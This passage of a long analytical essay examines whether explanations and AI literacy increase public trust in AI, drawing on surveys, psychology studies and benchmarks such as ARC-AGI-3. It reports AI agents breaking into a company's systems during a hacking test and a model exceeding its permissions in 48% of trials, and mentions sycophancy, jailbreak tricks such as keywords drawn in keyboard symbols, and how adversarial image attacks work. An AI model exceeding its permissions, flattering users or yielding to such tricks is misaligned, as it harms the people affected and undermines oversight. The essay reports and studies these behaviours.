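The claim that explanations make people trust AI more is partly right as a prediction about how people will feel. The average effect is probably small, and the medical experiments suggest that it depends more on whether people feel they understand than on whether they do. The jurors were also willing to let the health service use systems that gave them no explanation. The public may therefore be able to trust medical AI without understanding it, though whether people who know more about AI in general trust it more is a separate question.

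Justified trust is harder to produce. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues, whom Atf and Lewis quote, say that models people can interpret "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them". Most participants in these experiments didn't get better at discerning this, except when an explanation made an answer easy to check. A note pointing out that an apartment was odd also removed the harm that transparency had done. The participants were members of the public who had a few minutes with an unfamiliar system, so an auditor with months to study one might do better. But the results count against expecting an explanation on a screen to give ordinary users good grounds for trust.

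## Whether people who know more about AI trust it more

The experiments on explanations gave people a few minutes with a single system. Many supporters of AI education hope that people who understand the technology in general will trust it more. Scientists had the same hope for science long before chatbots existed.

### The deficit model and its critics

In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *The Public Understanding of Science*, a report by a committee chaired by the geneticist Walter Bodmer. The report argued that if the public understood science better, the country would be more prosperous and people would make better decisions. It also said that scientists had a duty to communicate with the public. Critics thought this kind of campaign assumed that people distrust science because they don't know enough about it, so teaching them more will make them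 more trusting. They called this assumption the deficit model. Unlike the argument from understanding, it doesn't cover whether that trust would be justified.

In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues tested the prediction by combining 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts had more favourable attitudes to science in general, but the correlation was below 0.1, so differences in knowledge were associated with less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. The link varied little between cultures and more between fields of science. The deficit model is right about the direction of the link on average, but the link is too weak for a campaign to rely on.

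The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers whose distrust of government scientists had little to do with ignorance. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. The government restricted sheep sales and expected to lift the restrictions within weeks, because its scientists thought the soil would soon bind the caesium. Clay soil does this, but in the acid peat of the Cumbrian hills, plants kept absorbing caesium and sheep kept eating the plants. The government lifted the last restrictions in 2012.

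The farmers also saw scientists ignore what they knew about sheep. When researchers penned some animals to test a treatment for the grass, farmers warned them that hill sheep don't thrive in pens, and the researchers later abandoned the experiment. Many farmers also suspected that the nearby Sellafield nuclear site had contaminated their land before Chernobyl. Teaching the farmers about radioactivity would not have answered these complaints. Wynne's study shows that distrust need not come from ignorance, but it covers only one dispute and can't show how common such well-informed distrust is.

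Before it reported on machine learning in 2017, the Royal Society commissioned a survey and a public dialogue. Only 9% of the people surveyed had heard the term "machine learning", though most knew of some of its uses. In the dialogue, participants wanted to know what a system was for, who would benefit and how much harm a mistake would do. They judged each use separately, as did the citizens' jurors who wanted different systems for strokes and for criminal justice.

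### Tested knowledge and felt knowledge

Researchers use "AI literacy" to mean knowledge of what AI is and how it works. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), 64% of 301 people surveyed online predicted that those who knew more about AI would want to use it more. In the same paper, all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

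Their seven studies generally found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question multiple-choice test about AI and then said how far they would let a chatbot write their assignments, such as a poem about falling in love in Venice. Students who got ten more questions right were about half a point less willing on a five-point scale. In another, 1,006 Americans chose between a human and an algorithm for tasks such as inventing a recipe or training new employees. Those with lower test scores were more willing to choose the algorithm, and the published statistics imply a correlation of about −0.3 between score and willingness.

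Tully and colleagues think that people who know little about AI find it magical. If a program can predict which jokes will be funny, they may suppose that it has a sense of humour, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. People who scored low on AI knowledge agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". But in the study with 1,006 Americans, this sense of magic statistically accounted for only about a tenth to a third of the link between knowledge and willingness to use AI. The link was weaker for tasks that people considered objective. In the last study it reversed for tasks that don't seem to need distinctly human qualities, and people who knew more were keener to hand those to AI.

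Some of this pattern may come from careless answers. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test and report using image generators she has never opened. Random answers average out near the middle of a scale, so careless respondents will seem keener than most on AI for jobs most people want humans to do, and less keen on it for jobs most people would give to AI. Tully and colleagues screened out people who failed simple attention checks in several of the studies, but such checks rarely catch every careless respondent.

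Willingness to use AI is also different from trust, which is the bigger difficulty. In a study of 1,000 people, low scorers were more receptive to AI even though they thought it less capable and feared its effects on humanity more. The study measured receptivity with four general statements, including "I trust companies using artificial intelligence as much as I trust other companies". On this measure, the correlation between score and receptivity was only about −0.07. So the strong results concern who wants to use AI for particular tasks, and there is very little evidence here that knowledge makes people distrust it.

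The largest study on the other side is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, with funding from the consulting firm KPMG. People with AI training and higher AI literacy used AI more, trusted it more and were more willing to accept it. Gillespie and colleagues asked directly about trust, including how trustworthy people thought AI systems were and whether they would rely on them. Knowledge was linked with trust in their statistical model, but confidence in laws, safeguards and the organisations that use AI was the strongest influence.

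The study measured AI literacy mostly by self-report. Participants said how much they felt they knew about AI, whether they could use it effectively and whether they had taken any training. About half reported limited knowledge and 61% had no training, yet 60% said they could use AI effectively. The researchers also checked one piece of knowledge and found that 47% of participants didn't know that social media platforms use AI, although 90% used those platforms.

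These two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different kinds of knowledge. In one, people who score higher on tests of AI knowledge are less inclined to use AI, while in the other, people who feel they know more about AI trust it more. Both could be true of the same people. Someone who chats with an AI system every day may come to feel that he understands it and can trust it, yet fail a test on how it works, which would be another case of the illusion of explanatory depth. Some people also tend to agree with any survey statement. They would claim both more knowledge and more trust, which would create a correlation even if neither affected the other.

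The two studies disagree about whether people who know more about AI use it more. Gillespie and colleagues found that people who reported more AI literacy used AI more. Tully and colleagues found, among 401 people, that those who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge had used AI tools more often over the previous six months. The studies may disagree because they measured knowledge differently, but researchers would have to give the same people both a test and a self-rating to find out.

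### Use and trust in American polls

Polls in the United States show that many people have started using AI without trusting it more. In March 2026, 51% of American adults said they had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 people. The share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%, and to create images from 16% to 24%. One in five had used it for medical advice.

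The share of people who thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time was 21% in March 2026, compared with 22% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The share who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI went from 47% to 45%. Both changes are too small to mean much in a poll with a margin of error of about three points. But opinions about AI's effects clearly worsened, with the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rising from 44% to 55%.

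People can find AI useful even if they trust it only some of the time. For example, someone can ask a chatbot for places to visit and then check the opening hours herself. In the poll, 49% of adults said they could trust AI's information "only some of the time", which was the most common answer. That answer may be accurate for systems with such uneven abilities, although the pollsters counted it as low trust.

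The poll also shows how answers varied with how much people felt they knew about AI:

| | Know a great deal | Know a good amount | Know just some | Know hardly anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can trust AI information most or almost all of the time | 25% | 26% | 19% | 12% |
| Can hardly ever trust it | 25% | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 44% | 44% | 37% | 12% |
| Very concerned about AI | 50% | 39% | 35% | 31% |
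| AI will do more good than harm in daily life | 40% | 40% | 33% | 22% |

People who feel they know hardly anything about AI trust it least, as the deficit model predicts. But people who claim a great deal of knowledge trust it no more than people who claim a good amount, and half of them are very concerned about AI. They are more than twice as likely as those who feel they know hardly anything to say that the people leading AI development don't represent their interests. Only about 200 people claimed a great deal of knowledge, so gaps of a few points in the table could easily be due to chance, but the 19-point gap in concern is probably real.

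People who know more about AI therefore seem to trust it more and also worry about it more. This makes sense if the trust and the worry are about different things. An engineer, for example, may rely on a chatbot's code and also worry that the chatbot will put her colleagues out of work.

Self-ratings can be misleading in this poll too. Among the youngest adults, born from 1997 onwards, 76% were confident that they could tell a real video from an AI-generated fake, but 38% had shared a video that they later found out was AI-generated. In the oldest group, born before 1946, 21% were confident and 12% had shared one. Confidence doesn't guarantee that people will spot fakes, but younger people aren't necessarily worse at it, since they probably watch and share far more videos.

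As in the Royal Society's dialogue, Americans' answers depended on what AI would be used for. They were evenly split on whether it would do more good or more harm in health care, but in education 64% expected more harm and 27% more good. A slight majority opposed letting the military use it to select targets, while opinion was about evenly divided on military surveillance. Eighty per cent would not take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor.

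The pollsters also asked people what they would want if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would want to rely on the AI alone, and 81% wanted both the AI and a human. Most of the citizens' jurors had accepted the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes, but they had to choose one of three systems. People may be willing to give up an explanation in return for accuracy and still want a doctor involved.

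Other polls also show use rising, though they measure it differently. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) reports that the share of adults who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, while the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* put the share of Americans who use AI tools "often" at 24% in August 2026, up from 17% the previous autumn.

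Levels of trust are harder to compare between polls because the answers depend heavily on the wording. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount and 58% trusted it little or not at all. Quinnipiac's figure of 21% came five weeks later, so most of the difference probably comes from how the question was worded. We can learn more from a change in one pollster's results over time than from a gap between two pollsters' results.

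One such comparison looks better for AI. In surveys by AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, the share of American adults who use chatbots daily rose from 6% to 11% between 2024 and 2026, and confidence in AI-generated information improved. Even so, 52% thought AI would do more harm than good to society over the next decade, and only 14% expected more good than harm. In another AP-NORC poll in October, covered in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast. People may be learning to trust chatbots' answers without becoming any happier about the AI industry.

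People who use AI heavily don't necessarily view it favourably either. On one question about AI in a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 23% of heavy users answered positively and 34% negatively. They were still more favourable than people who didn't use AI, of whom 11% answered positively and 46% negatively.

### Comparing countries

Across countries, how much people think they know about AI, how much they use it and how much they trust it correlate much more closely. Gillespie and colleagues divided their 47 countries into advanced economies, such as Germany and Japan, and emerging ones, such as India and Nigeria. In the emerging economies, 64% of people reported at least moderate knowledge of AI, 80% used it regularly and 57% trusted it, compared with 46%, 58% and 39% in the advanced economies. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's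 annual AI Index, shows the same pattern in the workplace. India and Nigeria rank highest for both trust in AI and workers' deliberate use of it, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic rank low on both.

The survey doesn't establish that Nigerians trust AI more than Germans do because they understand it better. Nigerians may see more to gain from AI, and the differences between the two groups of countries remained when Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education. The samples may also give too favorable a picture of the emerging economies. The survey was online, and in three countries the participants were more urban than the general population. Half of the whole sample had been to university.

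The pattern across countries reverses with a different measure of knowledge. Tully and colleagues compared an index of each country's AI talent, built from data such as job titles, programming activity and coursework, with answers to an Ipsos survey in 27 countries. People in a country with twice the talent score of another were on average about six percentage points less receptive to AI. The gap fell to under four points when the researchers adjusted for income, schooling and life expectancy, so part of it reflected lower receptiveness to AI in richer countries.

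The two measures rank the United States very differently. It had by far the highest talent score, but it came 34th out of 47 for the share of people who told Gillespie and colleagues that they had some AI training. The large number of AI engineers in California is little evidence of what a shop assistant in Ohio knows. Neither ranking is a good guide to how well ordinary people in each country understand AI, so we can't settle whether understanding brings trust by comparing countries.

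Changes within countries are a little more informative. Gillespie and colleagues had asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. By the time of the new survey, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI had risen from 34% to 71%. Average self-rated knowledge hadn't changed, and trust had fallen in most countries. The researchers suggest that people who used AI more had also seen more of its mistakes.

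Brazil fits the deficit model least well. Over two years, the share of Brazilians reporting at least moderate knowledge of AI rose from 38% to 63%, one of the largest increases anywhere. The share who were worried about AI also rose, from half to three quarters, and the share who thought its benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%. Learning about AI didn't prevent the increase in worry, though it may not have caused it.

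### What polls can't show about causes

Nearly all of this evidence is cross-sectional, meaning that researchers questioned each person once. If people who feel they know more about AI also trust it more, their knowledge may have led them to trust it, but it is just as possible that they trusted AI from the start, so they used it more and learned about it that way.

Some of the apparent effect of knowledge on trust could also be an effect of being young or well off. In the Quinnipiac poll, 64% of the youngest adults said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 11% of the oldest. 26% of the youngest trusted it most or almost all of the time, compared with 6% of the oldest. People in households earning over $200,000 a year also claimed more knowledge than others and were more trusting.

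According to Stanford HAI, 84% of AI experts in the United States expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. The experts know more about AI, but that may not explain their optimism. People who were hopeful about AI were presumably more likely to choose it as a career, and those who did now have a professional interest in its success.

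Repeated polls can't show how each person's trust changes if the pollsters question new people each time, as Gillespie and colleagues did. If everyone who tries a chatbot comes to trust it slightly more, while everyone who only reads about chatbots in the news comes to trust them slightly less, the national average could stay at 21% for years despite both changes. Researchers would have to follow the same people to see them.

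Tully and colleagues' studies have a related limitation. They varied the tasks people considered, but they measured what people knew without teaching them anything. A stronger test would offer an AI course to randomly chosen people and compare them some months later with people who hadn't taken it. It should also check whether the course made people better at telling an AI system's right answers from its wrong ones, which a change in average trust wouldn't show.

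## How different machine learning is from human thinking

The argument from difference depends on the claim that machine learning differs fundamentally from human thinking. This could mean that machines are made of different material and exchange information at a different speed, learn differently, use different concepts, make different errors, or have different motives. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, and they don't matter equally for trust. A man who asks a chatbot about his medicines has no reason to care that it runs on silicon unless the silicon affects the answer.

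### Material and bandwidth

Neil Lawrence bases his case for difference on how much people and machines can compute compared with how much they can communicate. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, called this ratio the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth.

Lawrence estimated the ratio of calculation speed to communication speed at about 10 for a desktop computer and about 10¹⁶ for a person. Communication speed is measured in bits per second, where one bit is the information in the result of one fair coin toss. In his public lecture *Artificial Intelligence: Reclaiming Control*, he expresses the same idea as the time needed to communicate one second's worth of calculations.

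| | Computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 60 billion bits a minute | 2,000 bits a minute |
| Calculations per second | About 100 billion | About a billion billion |
| Time to communicate one second's calculations | 20 minutes | 5 billion years |

Lawrence thinks that, compared with computers, we are all locked in like Jean-Dominique Bauby, a magazine editor who could only blink one eyelid after a stroke and needed about two minutes to write each word. Lawrence (2026) was still presenting the comparison in July, and had added Bauby's communication rate of six bits a minute.

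The figures are very rough. In a lecture at Oxford, Lawrence said that it is hard to estimate how much a brain computes, so he uses the size of the computer that might be needed to simulate one. Dividing his numbers gives a person about a billion years if each calculation counts as one bit, and about 60 billion if it counts as 64. Either way, the ratio is over a hundred trillion times larger for a person than for an ordinary computer. But today's chatbots run on far more powerful hardware. A single high-end AI chip performs around a million billion operations a second, and developers train models on tens of thousands of these chips, which together exceed Lawrence's estimate for a brain. This weakens his point about computing more than his point about communication.

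He thinks the difference leads people to misread machines because of how we cope with our own narrow channel. In one of his examples, a man comes home to find his partner sitting silently on the sofa and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she realises he knows her mother has died. They understand each other without a word because each has a detailed model of the other. We apply the same habit to anything complicated. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of simple moving shapes, and viewers saw motives and emotions in them.

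Lawrence argues that we likewise assume computers have our goals and limits, when they decide by using more data than we can imagine. Maria might picture her bank's software as a loan officer who disapproved of her missed payments, though it has only compared her with thousands of other borrowers. He also thinks this habit makes us worry about a more powerful version of ourselves and overlook the software that chooses what we read.

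The claim about material and bandwidth is true, but it explains less about trust than Lawrence suggests. People saw motives in Heider and Simmel's shapes, which computed nothing, so the mistake seems to come from our own tendency to see motives and could happen with almost any object. A chatbot's reply reaches us through the same narrow channel as a friend's letter. Whether we misjudge the reply depends on how the chatbot produced it and what errors it contains.

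### Ways of learning

A child hears perhaps 100 million words by her early teens. Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, roughly 100,000 times as much language. Children also learn by handling things and watching people long before they can read. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, points to young children as evidence that intelligence involves far more than language.

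People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and it records what they noticed and how they argued. The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada argues in Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026) that the models think in a more human-like way than we suppose. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) objects to dismissing them as "just next-token predictors" without further argument. That label describes what developers trained the models to do, and a system could learn a great deal about people to predict what they will write next.

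A year ago, many people would have added that humans can learn something new from a few attempts and machines can't. The ARC Prize Foundation built a test of this ability, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), with 135 small video games on a grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players have to rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

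An AI's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a typical successful person. If the person takes *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the score is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. An AI that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1%. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the version that treats all companies' models alike, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 99.9% with OpenAI's own software for preserving the model's reasoning between moves. In one run with that software, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

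The common claim that people solve 100% of these games means only that somebody solved each one. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, at least two people beat each game, out of about ten who usually tried it. Players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games, which are the easier ones.

The models' scores are harder to interpret, because some of the improvement may come from training on similar puzzles. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier tests, because a Google model used the puzzles' internal colour codes without being given them. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private test of puzzle games. Opus 5 worked out the rules of a familiar type of game before its first move, but did worse than an older Claude model when a game combined rules in an unusual way.

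A model can also match people's scores by a different method. Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording the turn number, coordinates, the direction it was facing and its planned moves. The human testers had no notepad. Astra's runs cost about $475 a game across the 55 test games, while the testers earned about $13 a game.

Developers train models very differently from how children learn, so this claim of difference is also true. But the gap that seemed most telling in March, in the ability to work out a new game in a few moves, had largely closed by September for games of this kind. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and real life is messier than a grid with fixed rules. Still, anyone who argues for distrusting AI because it can't do some particular thing should check whether it still can't.

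### Concepts

Adversarial examples are the clearest evidence that machines may sort the world differently from people. They are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a classifier's answer. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph of a panda that a neural network had labelled correctly with 58% confidence. After they changed every pixel very slightly, the photograph looked the same to people, but the network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

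The method turns training on its head, because it leaves the network's weights alone and changes the image to cause an error. Suppose a classifier's score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of an image's *n* brightness values. An attacker shifts each value by a tiny amount ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. The score then rises by

ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so invisible shifts in each value can add up to a large change in the score. Real networks aren't simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the attack to work.

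A related problem is shortcut learning, in which a system learns a rule that works on its training data but isn't the one people had in mind, as the program that recognised wolves by the snow did. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported showing people and image classifiers pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly went by the shape and said "cat", while the classifiers mostly used the texture and labelled the picture "elephant".

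Networks can use patterns that people don't see but that do help identify what is in a photograph. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs slightly so that a network would mistake a dog, for example, for a cat. They labelled the photographs with these mistakes and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network still classified ordinary photographs much better than chance, because it had learned patterns from the altered photographs that also occur in photographs of real cats.

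Such changes can also affect people. In a 2023 experiment by Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues, people saw two slightly altered versions of a picture and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. They were more likely than chance to choose the version that the researchers had altered to look more cat-like to a network, even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps on a 256-step scale. This suggests some overlap between human and machine vision, but the changes influenced people only slightly, while they made the networks give a completely different answer.

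Language models may have more in common with us. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that as models become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways. A representation is the pattern of numbers a model produces for an input. For each photograph in a set, Huh and colleagues found which others an image model treated as most similar, then checked whether a language model treated the matching captions as similar too. The overlap grew as the models improved, though it only reached about 0.16 out of a possible 1. If a model that has only read about beaches groups them the same way as one that has only seen images of them, both may have learned something about beaches themselves, and people may have learned it too.

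Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of this apparent agreement comes from how researchers measure it. Some measures give larger models higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 20 layers each allow 400 comparisons, and two with 40 allow 1,600, so deeper models are more likely to produce a close match by chance.

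Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the data so that each photograph had the wrong caption, and measured how much agreement was left. After this correction, most of the growing agreement in the models' overall arrangement of the data disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours survived. Chance explains little of the agreement that survived. If a measure compares each item's *k* nearest neighbours among *n* items, two unrelated models are expected to share only *k*/(*n* − 1) of them. With ten neighbours and 1,001 items, that is 1%, however large the models are.

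Researchers still disagree about whether models are converging. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that Gröger and colleagues' correction for choosing the best layers could itself have removed the overall agreement between models, so they consider the question open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, including with the human brain, "overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. It found that, on one measure, language models were more alike before training (0.864) than after it (0.612), so some of their similarity must come from their shared design. It also found that trained models agreed more in how they took in a problem than in how they reasoned about it.

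Even strong agreement between models would be only indirect evidence that they resemble people. Marcel Binz and colleagues made a direct comparison with Centaur, a model they introduced in 2025. They built it by training Llama 3.1 further on more than ten million choices that people had made in psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than the models psychologists had designed for the purpose.

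Critics doubt that Centaur shows much about how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, since it does not explain the mechanisms that produce people's choices and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually recall about seven. Binz and colleagues also trained Centaur specifically to imitate people, so its success is weak evidence of how similar an ordinary chatbot is to us.

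Jones (2026), in a lecture at Gresham College, argues that human concepts, unlike a language model's, are grounded in perception, action, culture and experience. Someone who can ride a bicycle knows something about bicycles that she could not have learned from reading. A model trained only on text may still classify and discuss bicycles much as she does.

The claim that machines use different concepts is partly true, and it is most convincing for image classifiers. Language models have internal features for recognisable things, such as Texas or preeclampsia, but they can combine familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways, as Claude does when it adds 36 and 59. Robinson and Lawrence (2025) take a similar middle position in *The Human Visual System Can Inspire New Interaction Paradigms for LLMs*. They think that treating language models as minds misleads people, but they see fundamental similarities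 between how these models process language and how people see.

### Errors

A system's errors matter more than its concepts to someone deciding whether to rely on it. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI's mistakes stand out for their weirdness rather than their frequency or seriousness. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and may well admit that she doesn't know much calculus. Schneier and Sanders say that a language model's errors are spread more evenly across topics, so it might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. They add that the model is just as confident when it is wrong.

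People can check each other's work more easily when errors cluster by topic. Suppose a system answers ten questions on each of ten topics and gets five of the 100 wrong. If all five errors are on one topic, a reader who finds one should expect four of the other nine answers on that topic (44%) to be wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, finding one barely helps her find the rest, because any other answer has only about a 4% chance of being wrong.

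The errors of 2026 models do seem to cluster, so this description doesn't fit them very well. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of a subject and where their developers could train them on answers a program can check. If so, we should expect more errors in other subjects. Opus 5's trouble with unusual puzzle games also seems to have occurred at the edge of what it had learned.

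But AI systems' mistakes may not cluster where people expect. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the foundation's earlier puzzles and similar tests, cites a finding that the tasks people find difficult are not generally the ones AI systems get wrong. For example, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did very badly at the benchmark's puzzle games, even though it had solved longstanding problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture.

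OpenAI traced part of that failure to the test's settings, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. When OpenAI's researchers let the model keep its reasoning and condense long conversations, its scores tripled. Some of a model's apparent weirdness may therefore come from the software around it, which users usually can't see.

Developers can also reduce misplaced confidence. In September 2025, OpenAI researchers compared two small models on a test of obscure facts. The older one declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while the newer one declined 52% and got 26% wrong. They gave nearly the same number of right answers. So models can learn to decline questions they would otherwise get wrong, although more than half of the answers the newer model gave were wrong. Both models are older than the leading ones of 2026, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores don't show whether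 newer models do better at this, because players never have to say how sure they are.

Schneier and Sanders also list ways in which language models fail like people. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, as they do in opinion polls. Models tend to guess familiar place names, and some remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. People can trick them by pretending to be someone else or saying that a forbidden request is only a joke. But a model may also answer a dangerous question when someone draws the key word in keyboard symbols, which would hardly fool a person.

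For trust, the strongest of the five claims is that machine learning systems make different errors from people, but it needs rewording for 2026. A system's success at a hard task is weaker evidence that it will succeed at an easier one than a person's success would be. But the errors are not random, and people make some of them too. Whether people can learn to predict these errors is a separate question.

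### Motives

A language model lacks the needs and relationships that motivate people. Its tendencies come from its training, and some of them look human. Schneier and Sanders mention researchers who tested whether models work better when offered money or threatened with death. A chatbot can't spend money, so if such offers work, the most likely reason is that people in its training text try harder when they are paid.

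Imitation of this kind doesn't show that a model has the motive itself, or that it will act on it when nobody mentions money. It also doesn't rule out goals that a person in the same job wouldn't have. During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

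OpenAI was testing its own product on one kind of task, so the zero doesn't show that Astra will stay within its limits elsewhere. But the contrast between the two models does show that what a model will do to finish a task, whether or not we call that a "motive", can change sharply from one version to the next while its manner in conversation stays much the same. We don't usually have to allow for this in people. A lawyer who would be ashamed to invent a citation will almost certainly still be ashamed to do it a few months later.

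## Whether common sense misjudges AI systems

A client who has seen a lawyer handle one case well will usually trust her with another, because a little evidence about a person supports many conclusions. According to the argument from difference, people judge AI by the same common sense and are misled by it. Researchers have tested both claims, mostly by asking people to guess what a model will get right.

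### How people predict one another

People predict each other partly by considering what the other person believes and wants. If Anna wants bread and believes the bakery opens at eight, we expect to find her outside it at eight, even if we know it has closed down. We also imagine ourselves in someone else's place. Most of us can tell that a traveller who missed her train by a minute will be more annoyed than one who missed it by half an hour. And we infer general ability from a single performance. A patient who hears a doctor explain one illness well may assume the doctor knows about others.

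Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, use a model from school testing to describe how people judge ability. Each person has a level of ability and each task a level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty, so solving a hard problem is strong evidence of high ability, and failing an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. This works well for people because someone who can solve a differential equation can nearly always add fractions.

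It works for AI only if the same tasks are hard for AI and for people. Dreyfuss and Raux suppose that people estimate how difficult a task is for an AI system as

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI),

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Someone whose λ is 1 assumes that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux call this habit human projection.

The bar examination, which most American lawyers have to pass before they can practise, shows how the habit could mislead. Suppose that 80% of the candidates who would make competent lawyers pass, and 20% of the others do. If we start out thinking that a candidate has a 50% chance of being competent, her pass raises that to 80%. Now suppose that a language model trained on many past questions would pass 95% of the time if it could do a lawyer's work, and 80% of the time if it couldn't. Its pass raises the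 probability only from 50% to 54%. These numbers are invented, but a pass on any test is evidence of competence only to the extent that competent candidates are more likely to pass than incompetent ones.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) goes further and argues that success on a benchmark gives no theoretical reason to expect success on different questions. That may be true, but the problem isn't unique to AI. We trust the bar exam largely because we have long experience with people who passed it, and researchers could gain similar experience with models. Until they do, even specialists can assume too much from a model's results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers resemble people's, researchers may expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would.

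### Signs of sincerity

The AI researcher David Krueger used the bar examination in a wider argument about trust in 2026. He said that evolution shaped our sense of whom to trust, which responds to subtle signs that most people find hard to fake. Liars tend to get nervous and struggle to act normally. An AI system on a video call does not get nervous, so its calm and open manner is much weaker evidence of honesty. Training models to imitate people and win their approval also rewards behavior that looks trustworthy. As an example, Krueger cites sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter their users or hide unwelcome facts.

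He probably overrates our ability to read people. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 papers and found that people could tell lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. We often catch liars later, by checking what they told us, and we can check a chatbot's claims the same way.

His point about training still holds despite this objection. A sincere manner is evidence of honesty only if honest speakers have it more often than dishonest ones. If training gives every model a sincere manner, people can't use it to tell which models to believe.

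Some evidence suggests that training a model to have a pleasant manner can make it less reliable. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared several models before and after such training. The warmer versions made more mistakes on every test. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and by 4.9 points on trivia, and the average increase across four tests was about 60% of the original rate. A similar result would be very odd in doctors, and a patient may reasonably think that a kind doctor will take more care over her case.

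### Guessing what a model will get right

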